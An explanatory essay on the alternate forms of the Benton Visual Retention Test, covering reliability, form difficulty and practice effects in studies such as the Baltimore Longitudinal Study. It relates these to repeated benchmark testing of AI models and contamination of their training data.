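# The Benton test's alternate forms as a model for testing AI models repeatedly

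## What is the Benton test, and why does it have three forms?

The Benton Visual Retention Test is a short test of visual memory. A person looks at a card with a few geometric figures on it, the examiner takes the card away, and the person draws what was there. Clinicians use the test to look for the effects of brain injury, to help identify dementia, and to follow patients whose memory may be getting worse. It comes in three forms, each with ten designs, so an examiner can retest the same person with different designs.

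People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem. A system that has already been exposed to the questions may score well without being more capable. The obvious remedy is to ask new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Psychologists have been trying this with people for decades, and the Benton test is a small, well-documented example.

### The test and its history

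Arthur Lester Benton (1909–2006) was an American neuropsychologist who studied how brain damage affects thought and behaviour. In 1941 he joined the medical division of the US Navy, where he studied men with gunshot wounds to the front of the brain. Segabinazi (2014) traces the test to those years in *Evidências de validade do Teste de Retenção Visual de Benton*, a Brazilian doctoral thesis. Benton described the test in a 1945 article and published it a year later. He wanted a quick measure of immediate memory for things other than words and numbers, to go with the popular digit-span test, in which a person repeats back a string of digits.

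Benton trusted fixed procedures more than most clinicians of his day did. Segabinazi describes a 1964 study in which Benton compared two ways of identifying patients who had lost track of the date and time. A standard set of questions, with a cut-off based on healthy people's answers, identified more than half of the disoriented patients, while neurologists using their usual examination identified fewer than a third. His memory test takes the same approach. Everyone sees the same kind of card for the same length of time, and the examiner compares the score with norms, the typical scores of people of a given age and background.

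In 1955 Benton revised the test based on his clinical experience with it, adding designs and creating alternate forms. A form is a complete set of test items. An item is a single question or task, which in this test is a single design. Alternate forms contain different items but are meant to measure the same ability equally well and to be interchangeable. The current fifth edition, by Abigail Benton Sivan, has Forms C, D and E, with thirty designs in all. The publisher's catalogue entry, Pearson's *Benton Visual Retention Test*, gives a minimum age of eight and allows 15 to 20 minutes for the test and five for scoring.

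In each form the first two designs show one large figure. The other eight show two large figures and a smaller one off to the side, and the designs get harder as the set goes on. Under the usual procedure, Administration A, the person looks at a design for ten seconds and then draws it at once from memory, before going on to the next card. Administration B cuts the viewing time to five seconds, and Administration D adds a wait of fifteen seconds before the drawing starts. In Administration C the person simply copies the design with the card in view and no time limit. (The lettering is a nuisance: Form C is a set of designs, while Administration C is a way of using any of the sets.)

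The copying task helps show why someone draws badly from memory. Someone who copies well but draws badly from memory probably has a memory problem, whereas someone who cannot copy either may have trouble with seeing or drawing. In *Evidence of criterion validity for the Benton Visual Retention Test*, Zanini, Wagner and colleagues (2014) gave 16 older people with possible Alzheimer's disease and 50 healthy ones Form C to draw from memory and Form D to copy. The patients did worse on most of the scores, in both copying and memory. They were about eleven years older on average, and scores change with age even in healthy people, so the disease accounts for only part of the raw gap between the groups.

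### Scoring a drawing

The examiner works out two scores. The number correct is the number of designs that the person reproduced without any error, from 0 to 10. A design earns one point or nothing, and a single slip is enough to lose the point. The number of errors is a count of every mistake in all ten drawings. Segabinazi lists 56 specific errors in the scoring system, which fall into six groups:

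- omissions, where a figure or a detail inside it is missing;
- distortions, where the shape is wrong;
- perseverations, where the person repeats a figure from an earlier design;
- rotations, where a figure is at the wrong angle;
- misplacements, where a figure is in the wrong position on the page;
- size errors, where the proportions are off, for instance because the small figure is as big as the large ones.

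In an invented example, a design has a large circle on the left, a large square next to it and a small triangle at the far right. One person draws the circle correctly, stands the square on one corner and forgets the triangle. The drawing earns no point towards the number correct and adds two errors, a rotation and an omission. A second person draws all three figures in the right places but makes the triangle as big as the square. This drawing also earns no point, but it adds only one error, of size. If both people drew the other nine designs perfectly, both would have nine correct, and only their error scores would differ.

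The error total can in theory exceed 24 but rarely does, according to *Effect of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Memory and Emotional Recovery*, a study of patients with stroke and brain injury. Researchers also classify errors differently. Izábal Wong, Branco and Cotrena (2015), in *Memória episódica visual no envelhecimento*, used eight categories instead of six, with separate ones for figures a person adds and figures a person replaces with something else. Two studies may therefore report different counts of "omissions" or "distortions" even when the number correct is the same.

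Scoring requires judgement, but trained raters mostly agree. In *Interrater agreement on the Benton Visual Retention Test* (1990), two raters separately scored the Form C drawings of 277 men with an average age of 65. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached .963 for the number correct and .974 for the number of errors. They agreed less consistently on the kind of error. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was .976 for omissions, which are easy to see, and .737 for size errors. It was only .440 for misplacements on design 9, where raters had to judge whether a figure had moved too far.

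### Why a second test needs new designs

A single test measures a patient at one point in time, but clinicians often want to know about change, such as whether a patient has recovered since an operation or whether an older person's memory is getting worse. Early results can matter a good deal. Zanini and colleagues describe a study in which Kawas and colleagues tested 1,425 older adults and found that those who made more errors had a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease up to 14 years later.

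Taking the test once can change a patient's score the next time. Suppose a patient gets six designs right in March and eight in June. The patient's memory may have improved, or taking the test in March may have raised the June score. A practice effect is a change in score caused by earlier testing rather than by a change in ability. There are two kinds of practice effect, and new designs address only one.

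Item-specific practice is the gain from remembering the particular items of an earlier test. If the card with the circle, the square and the triangle comes up again in June, the patient will have seen it for twenty seconds in total instead of ten, and will have drawn it once already. Izábal Wong and colleagues tested fairly directly how well people remember the designs, though over minutes rather than months. They had 20 young and 20 older adults, all healthy, draw the ten designs of Form C in the usual way. Twenty minutes later, they asked the participants without warning to draw all ten again, without showing them the cards. The younger adults did better.

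That result suggests a problem with reusing a form. How much people benefit from having seen it before probably depends on how good their memory is, which is what the test measures. A healthy person might gain several points from repeating Form C, while a person with dementia might gain none. If so, an examiner could not correct for the repeat by subtracting the same number of points from everyone's score.

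Test-specific practice is the gain from knowing a test's format, procedure or strategy, and it carries over to new items. A patient may learn in one session that the small figure at the side counts as much as the large ones, and look for it in the next session even though the designs are different. Or the patient may find that naming the shapes helps. Okamoto, Seiyama and colleagues (2024), in *Role of the left posterior middle temporal gyrus in shape recognition*, note that clinicians have often heard patients repeat the names of the shapes aloud while looking at the card and again while drawing. A patient who memorizes "circle, square, small triangle" on Form C can use the same method on Form D.

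Switching forms removes the first kind of gain but not the second. Pearson says the three forms "allow for retesting while minimizing practice effects", which is fair if "minimizing" isn't taken to mean "removing". Only experiments on people who take the test more than once can show how large the remaining gain is.

New designs also bring a risk, because one set may be harder than another. Okamoto and colleagues gave 18 healthy volunteers the test twice in a day, half an hour apart. In one run magnetic pulses disturbed a region on the left side of the brain, and in the other the volunteers heard only a recording of the machine's clicks. The researchers used two forms to avoid practice effects. Accuracy was lower under the pulses on the last three designs, the most complex ones, and did not differ significantly on the rest. But by their description, they used one form for the control run and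 the other for the run with pulses. If the last few designs were harder in the form used with the pulses, accuracy on them would have been lower even without the pulses.

Counterbalancing is a standard precaution against this. *A randomised controlled intervention trial evaluating the efficacy of a Mediterranean dietary pattern*, a diet trial in healthy older adults, spread Forms C, D and E across the participants so that a harder form would not go mainly to one group and be mistaken for an effect of the diet. Counterbalancing protects a comparison between groups, but it does much less for a single patient with one score on Form C and another on Form D, because the clinician has to rely on the two forms being equally hard.

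### The same problem with AI models

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use the Benton forms as a pattern for testing AI. This comparison draws on two separate literatures, one on retesting people and one on evaluating AI models, and a finding in the first does not automatically hold in the second. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts to fit a mass of data. Developers and outside evaluators measure what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They usually test more than once. A developer tests a model at several points in training, after each important change, and again when its successor is ready. Evaluators may want to know whether a new version has a dangerous ability that the last one lacked. Like clinicians, they want to measure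 change, and they can trust the result only if the test is as hard as it was before.

Item leakage, which many researchers call contamination, can make a benchmark worthless but is mostly not a problem for cards used in a clinic. It happens when test items or their answers get into a model's training data or into what the model can consult during the test. If somebody posts a benchmark's questions and answers on a website, a developer may gather that site along with millions of others to train the next model, which may then give the right answers from memory. A model that can search the web during the test may find the answers even if it never trained on them. The usual defence is to use held-out items, which are kept from the public and from those who train the model. Benton's thirty designs never needed this protection. Pearson sells all of them in a booklet, which does little harm as long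 as patients do not study it before their appointments.

A frozen model, meaning one whose weights do not change between two tests, is in one respect easier to retest than a person. Taking a test always changes a person in some way, but answering questions does not change the model's weights. Unless the system around the model saves notes or past conversations for it to read, the model starts the second test in the same state as the first. With AI, the gain from earlier testing therefore appears mostly in a later model, whose training data may include the old questions, or whose developers have learned from the old scores what to work on. That model may have been trained on everything published about the test since its predecessor took it, while a patient who moves from Form C to Form D has only the memory of one afternoon with ten cards.

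## How alike are Forms C, D and E?

Pearson describes the Benton test's three sets of designs as "alternate, equivalent forms". People who do well on one form tend to do well on the others, but the forms are not equally hard. Healthy adults make almost one more error on Form D than on Form C, and a typical adult makes only about four errors in all. A clinician who uses Form C this year and Form D a few years from now may therefore see a decline even if the patient's memory hasn't changed, because the Form D designs are harder.

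### True scores and measurement error

Psychologists usually approach this question through classical test theory, which starts from a simple equation:

X = T + E

X is the score a person gets on one occasion. T is the true score, the average the person would get over a very large number of testings if none of them affected the next. E is measurement error, the amount by which luck, a lapse of attention or a strict scorer moves X away from T. On the Benton test, X can be a count of the errors a person makes in the drawings, which are different from measurement error. A man with a true score of 4 drawing errors might make 3 on Monday and 6 on Thursday, so E would be −1 and then +2.

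Lewis (2018), in *CTT and Reliability*, derives the reliability of a test from this equation. Scores vary between people partly because their true scores differ and partly because of measurement error. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation (SD). Lewis assumes that measurement error has the same variance at every level of true score. The variance of the observed scores is then the sum of two parts:

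σ²(X) = σ²(T) + σ²(E)

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, σ²(T) / σ²(X). At a reliability of 0.80, real differences between people produce four fifths of the variance in a test's scores, and measurement error produces the rest. Lewis shows that this share is also the squared correlation between observed and true scores. Measurement error is unrelated to the true score, so the covariance of X and T is σ²(T). The squared correlation is the square of that covariance divided by σ²(X) × σ²(T), which simplifies to σ²(T) / σ²(X).

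Nobody can observe a true score, so calculating this ratio takes more than a single set of scores. It can be calculated from two strictly parallel forms, on which each test-taker has the same true score and the same error variance. A person's scores on the two forms are X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂. The measurement errors are unrelated to each other and to T, so the scores share only T, and their covariance is σ²(T). Both sets of scores have the same variance, σ²(X), so the product of their standard deviations is also σ²(X). Dividing the covariance by this product gives the correlation between the forms, σ²(T) / σ²(X). The correlation between strictly parallel forms therefore equals their reliability, and OnlineStatBook's *Reliability* gives this as the classical definition of the term.

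This argument rests on the assumption that the forms are parallel. A high correlation cannot prove that they are, because it is unaffected by a constant difference between two sets of scores. Suppose five people make 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 errors on one form and 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10 on another. The correlation is 1.0, but each person made one more error on the second form. To find out whether two forms are equally hard, a researcher also has to compare the average scores.

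Two forms of a test can correlate well and still differ in difficulty. *Equivalent short forms of the Situational Feature Recognition Test 2* describes two forms of a test in which people pick out the actions and goals that fit a social situation. Among 101 participants, scores on the two forms correlated 0.76 for correct choices and 0.78 for wrong choices. On the questions about goals, however, participants averaged 4.99 wrong choices on Form 1 and 3.33 on Form 2.

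### How reliable is the Benton test?

The test's manual reports a test–retest reliability of 0.85, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. It reports an alternate-form reliability, the correlation between their scores on two forms, of 0.79 to 0.84. *Adult Life Span Changes in Immediate Visual Memory and Verbal Intelligence* (Giambra, Arenberg and colleagues, 1995) cites the 1974 edition for a range of 0.79 to 0.85. By these figures, switching forms changes people's ranking only slightly more than repeating the same form does.

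Other work has produced lower figures. *A randomised controlled intervention trial evaluating the efficacy of a Mediterranean dietary pattern* cites a 2009 study by Messinis and colleagues of healthy adults and stroke patients, which found a test–retest reliability of 0.78 for the number correct and 0.57 for the number of errors. Giambra and colleagues themselves found correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 between forms for the number of errors.

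Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of people. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory* explains that a test has a lower reliability in a group of similar people than in a mixed one, because the measurement error stays the same while people's true scores differ less. If a test has a reliability of 0.85 in one group, its reliability will be 0.74 in a group with half the variance in true scores. Giambra and colleagues studied healthy and highly educated volunteers, which would tend to lower the correlation, but the volunteers also ranged widely in age, which would tend to raise it. The chapter advises researchers to estimate reliability for the people they are testing rather than borrow a figure from an earlier study.

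Scoring explains little of the unreliability. In *Interrater agreement on the Benton Visual Retention Test*, disagreements between the two raters accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variance in either score. A correlation of 0.71 between forms leaves 29 per cent to explain. Most of that must come from the people, who concentrate better on some days and some drawings than on others, and from the designs, which may suit one person better than another.

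The manual also reports some figures that are hard to reconcile with interchangeable forms. Scores for drawing immediately (Administration A) and drawing after a fifteen-second delay (Administration D) correlate from 0.40 to 0.83, depending on which forms the examiner combines. If the forms were strictly parallel, the choice of forms should not affect the correlation, though small samples could also cause this variation.

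### How much can a score change by chance?

A clinician who has two scores from one patient needs to know how far apart they can be when nothing has changed. If the patient's true score is the same both times and the forms are parallel, T drops out of the difference:

X₂ − X₁ = E₂ − E₁

The two measurement errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ²(E). If r is the reliability, σ²(E) is SD² × (1 − r). The typical size of a chance difference, known as the standard error of a difference, is therefore

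SD × √(2(1 − r))

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores.

| Reliability figure | r | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, test–retest | 0.85 | 0.55 SD |
| Messinis and colleagues, number correct | 0.78 | 0.66 SD |
| Giambra and colleagues, lowest correlation between forms | 0.71 | 0.76 SD |
| Messinis and colleagues, number of errors | 0.57 | 0.93 SD |

About one unchanged patient in three will show a difference larger than the standard error. To limit false alarms to one in twenty, a clinician would have to ignore any change smaller than 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.07 SD if the reliability is 0.85 and 1.49 SD if it is 0.71. With a reliability of 0.71, a patient could fall from the middle of the healthy range to the bottom tenth, and the clinician still couldn't say with confidence that anything had changed.

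Some memory tests are less reliable. In *Test-retest stability of the Continuous Visual Memory Test in elderly persons* (1998), 92 healthy older people took this visual memory test twice, about a year apart. Their total scores correlated only .49, which makes the standard error of the difference between two scores slightly larger than the standard deviation of the scores. The study gives standard errors and 90 per cent cut-offs so that clinicians can tell a meaningful change from ordinary fluctuation.

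The formula is only approximate for the Benton test because it assumes that measurement error is the same for everyone. Someone who made one error last time can improve by at most one, while someone who made ten can improve or worsen by many. The formula also assumes that both forms are equally hard. If they are not, the difference in difficulty becomes part of the patient's change score.

### The Baltimore comparison

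Giambra and colleagues took their data from the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging, which began in 1958 and asked its volunteers to return about every two years for medical and psychological tests. The researchers gave men the Benton test from 1960 and women from 1978, usually at every third or fourth visit, so six to eight years passed between tests. The paper covers 1,163 men and 558 women, aged 17 to 102 when they first took the test. It excludes anyone who had had a stroke or developed dementia, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy or a major psychiatric illness. Of the men, 112 took the test a fifth time, about 25 years after the first.

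Everyone took the forms in the same order. The National Institute on Aging's *Normal Human Aging*, which lists the study's tests, gives the order as C, E, D, then C again. The fifth testing used Form E. No one therefore took the same form twice in a row, and at least eighteen years passed before a form was scheduled again.

Giambra and colleagues called the forms "equivalent", in quotation marks, and checked whether they were. At the second, third and fourth testings, some participants drew an extra form after the scheduled one. This gave the researchers two scores from the same person at the same testing, too close together for ageing to affect them.

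| Testing | Form drawn first | Form drawn second | Participants | Correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | E | C | 170 men, 253 women | 0.71 | 0.57 more errors on E |
| Third | D | E | 189 men | 0.74 | 0.18 more errors on D |
| Fourth | C | D | 172 men | 0.71 | 0.88 more errors on D |

Giambra and colleagues concluded that D was the hardest form and C the easiest, and noted that the comparisons in Benton's manual suggested the same order. Form C is clearly easier than the other two, since both differences would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < .001). The evidence that D is harder than E is weak, because the small difference between them could easily have arisen by chance.

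Giving a 60-year-old man Form D instead of Form C adds 0.88 errors, about as many as seven years of ageing, which is roughly how long these volunteers waited between tests. The ageing estimate comes from a curve that Giambra and colleagues fitted to the men's first scores, which predicts about 4.3 errors at age 60 and about 5.1 at age 67.

For a single person, however, chance matters more than the choice of form. The paper does not report how much the difference between two forms varied from person to person, but this can be calculated from the published figures. For Forms E and C, the average difference was 0.57 errors and the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, was 4.37. The standard error was therefore 0.13, and multiplying it by the square root of 423, the number of participants, gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 errors. The other two comparisons give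 2.6 and 2.7. One person's scores on two forms therefore often differed by three errors or more, even at a single testing.

Averaging the scores of several hundred people mostly cancels out this chance variation, but not the difference in difficulty between the forms. Averaging over more people, or over more runs of an AI model, makes the result more precise without reducing that difference, so an evaluator could end up precisely measuring how much harder the second form was.

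The figure of 2.7 also casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Among men who were 70 to 75 at the later of two testings about seven years apart, 44 per cent made no more errors than they had the first time. Giambra and colleagues took results like this to mean that memory had not declined in a substantial minority. But the group made an average of 1.26 more errors the second time. If every man had declined by that much, chance variation of the size seen between two forms at one testing would still have left about 39 per cent with the same score or a better one. Chance may therefore explain why many of the men seemed not to have declined.

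### How the order of the forms exaggerated decline

Because everyone in Baltimore started with the easiest form, people tended to look worse at later testings even if their memory had not changed. Going by the differences in the table, someone whose memory stayed the same would make about 0.57 more errors at the second testing than at the first, 0.88 more at the third, and 0.57 more at the fifth. Only the fourth testing, which used Form C again, allowed a fair comparison with the first.

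Older people make more errors as the years pass, so the unequal forms biased the scores in the direction the researchers expected, which made the bias easy to mistake for a finding. Giambra and colleagues called the bias small. But among men who were 64 to 69 at the later testing, errors rose by an average of only 0.48 over about seven years, which is less than the difference between Forms E and C.

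The form did not account for the whole of that increase, because the researchers pooled all the seven-year intervals in this part of the analysis. Some men had gone from Form C to Form E, which made them look worse, and others had gone from Form D back to Form C, which made them look better. As a by-product of the pooling, these effects partly cancelled out. They would not have done so in an analysis of only the first two testings.

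Of the 206 women retested about seven years after their first test, 199 drew both Form C and Form E at the second testing. This allowed a better check, because the researchers could compare change from C to C with change from C to E in almost the same women. They used a regression, a formula that predicts each woman's change from her age and her first score. When they replaced the E scores with the C scores, the effects of age and first score hardly changed. The formula's constant term, which raises or lowers everyone's predicted change equally, fell from 2.18 to 1.64 errors.

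That drop of 0.54 almost equals the 0.57 difference in difficulty between the two forms. Many of the same women contributed to both figures, so the match does not independently confirm the difference. But it suggests that the harder form added about the same number of errors for everyone, whatever their age or first score. A researcher could correct for such a difference by subtracting a constant, which would not have worked if the harder form had mainly affected older or weaker participants.

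When the researchers compared Form C scores with later Form C scores, some of the apparent decline in younger women disappeared. In four of the age groups under 64, women made more errors on Form E than they had on Form C seven years earlier, but fewer when they drew Form C again. None of these changes was statistically significant. Women aged 64 to 75 still declined, although the decline was smaller in the younger half of that group and larger in the older half. Only about a quarter of the men had matching forms, and their results were more mixed. In five age groups, the men's errors rose less, or fell more, on matching forms than on different ones, and the reverse was true in the other three.

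The longest reliable comparison covered 19 years, and 93 per cent of the men in it took the same form both times, either C at the first and fourth testings or E at the second and fifth. Restricting the analysis to these men made no real difference to the results. Memory for designs does seem to get worse from the mid-sixties onwards, and the unequal forms mainly affected how large the decline looked and how early it seemed to begin.

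Comparing scores on the same form has its own weakness, because people may remember designs they have drawn before. This effect is probably small after seven years, but it would raise the later scores, just as an easier form would.

A difference between forms matters less for some uses of the same data. Zonderman, Giambra and colleagues (1995), in *Changes in Immediate Visual Memory Predict Cognitive Impairment*, described the forms as "parallel" and asked whether worsening scores could give early warning of Alzheimer's disease. They compared seven participants who developed the disease with 364 who did not, using two tests about six years apart. All seven made more errors on the second test, with scores ranging from 8 to 13 errors. One went from 2 errors to 13. The difference between two forms cannot explain a change of that size. But it could explain much of a one-error change, which a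 clinician hoping to catch the disease early would want to notice.

### Separating difficulty from practice

When participants drew two forms at one testing, they all drew them in the same order, so practice on the first form may have improved their scores on the second. The raw differences in score between the forms would then reflect practice as well as difficulty. If practice helped, Form C would have looked easier than it was at the second testing, where it came after E, and so would Form D at the fourth, where it came after C.

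Fortunately, each form came first in one pair and second in another, so simple algebra can separate the two effects. The calculation below does not appear in Giambra and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their published averages. Let c, d and e be the average number of errors people make on Forms C, D and E when they draw that form first. Let p be the number of errors added by drawing a form second, so that p is negative if practice helps. The three comparisons then give three equations:

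- e − (c + p) = 0.57
- d − (e + p) = 0.18
- (d + p) − c = 0.88

Adding the equations for the second and third testings removes e and gives d − c − 2p = 0.75. The equation for the fourth testing is d − c + p = 0.88. Subtracting the first result from this leaves 3p = 0.13, so p is about 0.04. People made slightly more errors on the form they drew second, a practice gain of about −0.04 errors.

With this value in the equations, Form D is harder than Form C by about 0.84 errors, Form E is harder than C by about 0.61, and D is harder than E by about 0.22. These are close to the raw differences, so the order in which people drew the forms does not explain why C looked easier.

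The t-statistics imply a standard error of about 0.10 for p, so the data are compatible with a practice gain of up to about 0.16 errors or a loss of up to about 0.24. The corresponding range for the gap between D and C is roughly 0.5 to 1.1 errors, and the gap between D and E could be zero.

The equations also assume that the forms differ by the same amount in all three groups, and that being given second has the same effect in each. But more than half of the people at the second testing were women, while those at the third and fourth were all men who had been in the study for longer. If hard designs cause more errors in older people than in younger ones, the quantities in the three equations differ slightly, and the estimates could be off by more than the standard errors suggest.

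A value of p near zero also doesn't mean that practice has no effect on the Benton test. Drawing ten more designs may tire people, and tiredness could have cancelled out a small gain. The extra form was also the one the participants had taken at their previous testing, about six or seven years before, so p includes the effect of anything they still remembered of it. Most importantly, all the participants in these comparisons had taken the test at least once in an earlier year and had just drawn another ten designs. If people learn how to approach the test mainly on their first attempt, the calculation would miss most of the gain from practice.

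### Longer forms

A correction for difficulty would remove the average gap between two forms, but each person's score would still vary by chance. With only ten designs, one lapse can noticeably change the result. Steck (2005), in *A revision of A. L. Benton's Visual Retention Test (BVRT)*, notes that critics have often found the test's reliability too low. To address this, Steck selected designs from various forms of the original test and built two parallel forms of 20 designs each.

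Making a test longer helps because true scores add up faster than measurement errors do. If a person takes two parallel forms and adds the scores together, the true score doubles, and its variance becomes four times as large. The measurement errors are independent and partly cancel out, so their variance only doubles. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the resulting formula in 1910. For a test of twice the length, it is

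new reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Doubling a form with a reliability of 0.71 should therefore raise the reliability to 0.83. The standard error of a difference would fall from 0.76 to 0.58 of a standard deviation, almost as low as the manual's retest figure implies for the ten-design test. Steck did not measure either improvement; both are calculated from the formula, which assumes that the added designs are as good as the old ones.

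Steck found that the longer forms were more reliable. They were also more sensitive, identifying more of the people who were impaired. Their specificity, the share of unimpaired people whom the test clears, stayed the same. Steck also examined how age and education affect the scores and provided norms for four age groups between 15 and 70.

Twenty designs take longer to draw than ten, and an impaired patient may find the last ones discouraging. Steck therefore analysed the designs with a Rasch model, in which the chance of drawing a design correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the design's difficulty. This puts all the designs on one scale from easy to hard. A person who fails several in a row is unlikely to succeed on harder ones, so Steck suggests that examiners can stop after four consecutive failures without seriously affecting the score. The revision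 has two forms instead of three, so a patient who comes back for a third test will have to draw some of the same designs again.

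## Does a new form prevent practice effects in people?

A new form removes most of the gain people make when they retake a memory test within a few weeks, because most of that gain comes from remembering the items. A smaller gain can remain because people also learn how to take the test. Studies of the Benton test itself provide little clear evidence. The most useful results come from experiments with similar tests, in which some people repeat a form and others switch to a new one.

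### Repeating the Benton test

Published reviews describe the retest evidence on the Benton test as conflicting, since scores changed between testings in some studies and not in others. *A twelve-year longitudinal study of neuropsychological function in non-saturation professional divers* (Bast-Pettersen, Skare and colleagues, 2014) followed people who repeated a single form. To find out whether diving harms the brain, the researchers tested 50 male students at a professional diving school, who were 25 years old on average, and tested them again six and twelve years later. They used the same version of every test throughout to keep the results comparable. Each time, the men drew Form C from memory in the usual way.

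These are the average scores of the 37 men who came to the last session, one of whom had missed the second:

| | First testing | After 6 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number correct | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Number of errors | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The men did slightly better at the end than at the start, but the difference was not statistically significant for either score. That doesn't rule out a practice effect. The published p-value for errors implies that the results are compatible with anything from about 0.8 fewer errors at the end to about 0.2 more. The men also had little room to improve, since they made only about two errors at the start.

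Diving accidents may have hidden part of the group's improvement. At the start, one man had a history of decompression illness, which is caused by gas bubbles in the body. By the last session, 27 per cent of the men did. Men with a history of the illness made about 1.3 more errors on the Benton test than the others. If the illness caused those errors, it added about 0.3 errors to the group's average by the last session, and the improvement would have been roughly twice as large without it. Bast-Pettersen and colleagues thought the illness was the more plausible explanation, but they could not rule out that impatient men both have more accidents and check the designs less carefully.

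The same men improved significantly on Block Design, in which people arrange patterned blocks to match a picture. Bast-Pettersen and colleagues note that practice helps most on tests that put people under time pressure, require an unfamiliar kind of response, or have a single solution that is easy to grasp. Block Design gives extra points for speed, while people taking the Benton test can spend as long as they like on each drawing and correct mistakes they notice.

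Volunteers in the Baltimore study switched forms every time and waited six to eight years between tests, which is plenty of time to forget ten designs. The study is therefore of little use to a clinician who wants to retest a patient next month. The clinician needs evidence from shorter intervals that shows whether switching forms makes a difference.

### Experiments that compare old and new forms

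The Brief Visuospatial Memory Test–Revised is similar to the Benton test. A person looks at six abstract figures for ten seconds and then draws as many as possible from memory, each in its correct position. The main difference is that the person sees the same six figures three times in a session, drawing them after each look. Each figure earns up to two points, one for its shape and one for its position. Both this test and a companion test for words, the Hopkins Verbal Learning Test–Revised, have six forms. In the Hopkins test, the examiner reads a list of twelve words aloud three times, and the person repeats as many as possible after each reading.

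Earlier studies had typically found large gains on repeated forms and much smaller ones on new forms, but most had not compared the two directly. Benedict and Zgaljardic (1998) did so in *Practice effects during repeated administrations of memory tests*, using one memory test for words and one for figures. They divided healthy people into two groups with similar age, education, estimated IQ and initial memory scores, and tested everyone four times, two weeks apart. Scores rose significantly in the group that took the same forms every time. In the group that took new forms every time, scores for words did not rise, but scores for figures rose a little.

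*Effects of using same- versus alternate-form memory tests during short-interval repeated assessments* (Benedict, 2005) reports the same comparison in 34 patients with multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord that often affects memory. Benedict randomly assigned the patients to the two groups and retested them after a week. Patients who took the same forms again gained more than those who switched, and their gains were often large enough to make their second scores a poor measure of memory.

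A large gain from repeating a form could easily hide a real decline, since a patient whose memory had worsened might still get the same score a week later. The gain from repeating a Benton form is probably smaller, because a person sees each design only once in a session, for ten seconds, and has less chance to memorize it.

The small gain that Benedict and Zgaljardic's healthy participants made on new figures is harder to interpret. They may have learned something about the test that carried over from one set of figures to the next. But the later forms may also have been easier.

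In *The alternate-form reliability study of six variants*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared the difficulty of the forms in China. They gave each of 120 healthy adults one randomly chosen form of each test, and gave another 20 people all six forms. On both tests, Forms 3, 5 and 6 were easier than Forms 1, 2 and 4. Someone who took the harder forms first would therefore seem to improve even without a practice effect. The Chinese results can only suggest that this happened in the earlier experiment. The ranking of the forms is also uncertain, because each random group had only 20 people.

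### Why some of the gain remains

If item-specific and test-specific practice add together, simple arithmetic can separate them:

gain on the same form = item-specific practice + test-specific practice

gain on a new form = test-specific practice + any points gained because the new form is easier

If the two forms are equally hard, subtracting the gain on a new form from the gain on a repeated form gives the part of the gain that is specific to the items. Benedict's patients gained more on repeated forms than on new ones, which suggests that at least part of their improvement came from remembering the items.

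People can remember test items surprisingly well. *Brief International Cognitive Assessment for MS (BICAMS)* (Benedict, Amato and colleagues, 2012), a set of recommendations for testing people with multiple sclerosis, describes an experiment with word lists in which participants came back two weeks after their first session. Those who heard the same list again remembered about as many words after one reading as they had after several readings in the first session. Those who heard a different list did not have this advantage, which is why using a new form works.

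People keep what they have learned about the task when the form changes. They may learn to name the shapes and to use their time better. Bast-Pettersen, who has given the Benton test as a clinician, observed that scores can be lower when impatient people do not use the full ten seconds to check the details of a design.

Differences in familiarity may explain why Benedict and Zgaljardic found a remaining gain for figures but not for words. Most adults have had to remember shopping or to-do lists, so they already have some method for it. Few regularly look at abstract figures for ten seconds and draw them from memory, so they have more to learn at the first session. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it fits the observation that practice helps most when a test requires an unfamiliar response.

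### When no gain is not the same as no practice

A total score can hide a practice effect if the new form is harder or if only some of the tasks improve. In *Auto-Global Examination of Mental State (Auto-GEMS)*, Pucci, Contemori and colleagues (2024) describe a ten-minute online test for Italian speakers. It has eleven short tasks, each worth up to nine points, and comes in two versions, A and B. About a month after taking Version A, 73 healthy people took it again and another 39 took Version B. Those who repeated Version A gained a statistically significant 2.19 points in total. Those who switched to Version B scored 0.24 points lower, and Pucci and colleagues reported no evidence of a practice effect in that group.

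The results for the separate tasks are less clear. In two of them, people had to recall six words immediately and again about five minutes later. In another, they had to choose the correct meaning of a metaphor.

| Average change in points | Version A again | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering words immediately | +0.84 | +0.54 |
| Remembering words after a delay | +1.01 | +0.81 |
| Understanding a metaphor | −0.12 | −0.92 |
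| The other eight tasks together | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Total | +2.19 | −0.24 |

People who switched versions had new words, but their scores on the two memory tasks still rose by 1.35 points, compared with 1.85 for people who had the same words again. Perhaps they now expected to be asked for the words a second time and tried harder to remember them. Neither gain in the smaller group was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance, but a group of 39 is too small to rule out a real gain.

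The fall in the metaphor score cancelled out most of the improvement in memory. The metaphor task has one question, worth nine points, so an average fall of 0.92 means four more of the 39 people got it wrong on Version B than on Version A. The Version B question may have been harder, or four people may have made careless mistakes. Since everyone took Version A first, the experiment cannot separate the difficulty of Version B from the effect of practice. The comparison would have been much clearer if half of them had started with Version B.

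Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) observe in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* that earlier research on retesting focused mainly on general ability scores. That can be a problem, because a researcher who had only the total Auto-GEMS scores would not know that the gain on the repeated version was mainly in memory. Two of the eleven tasks accounted for four-fifths of that gain.

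### How large are practice effects, and how long do they last?

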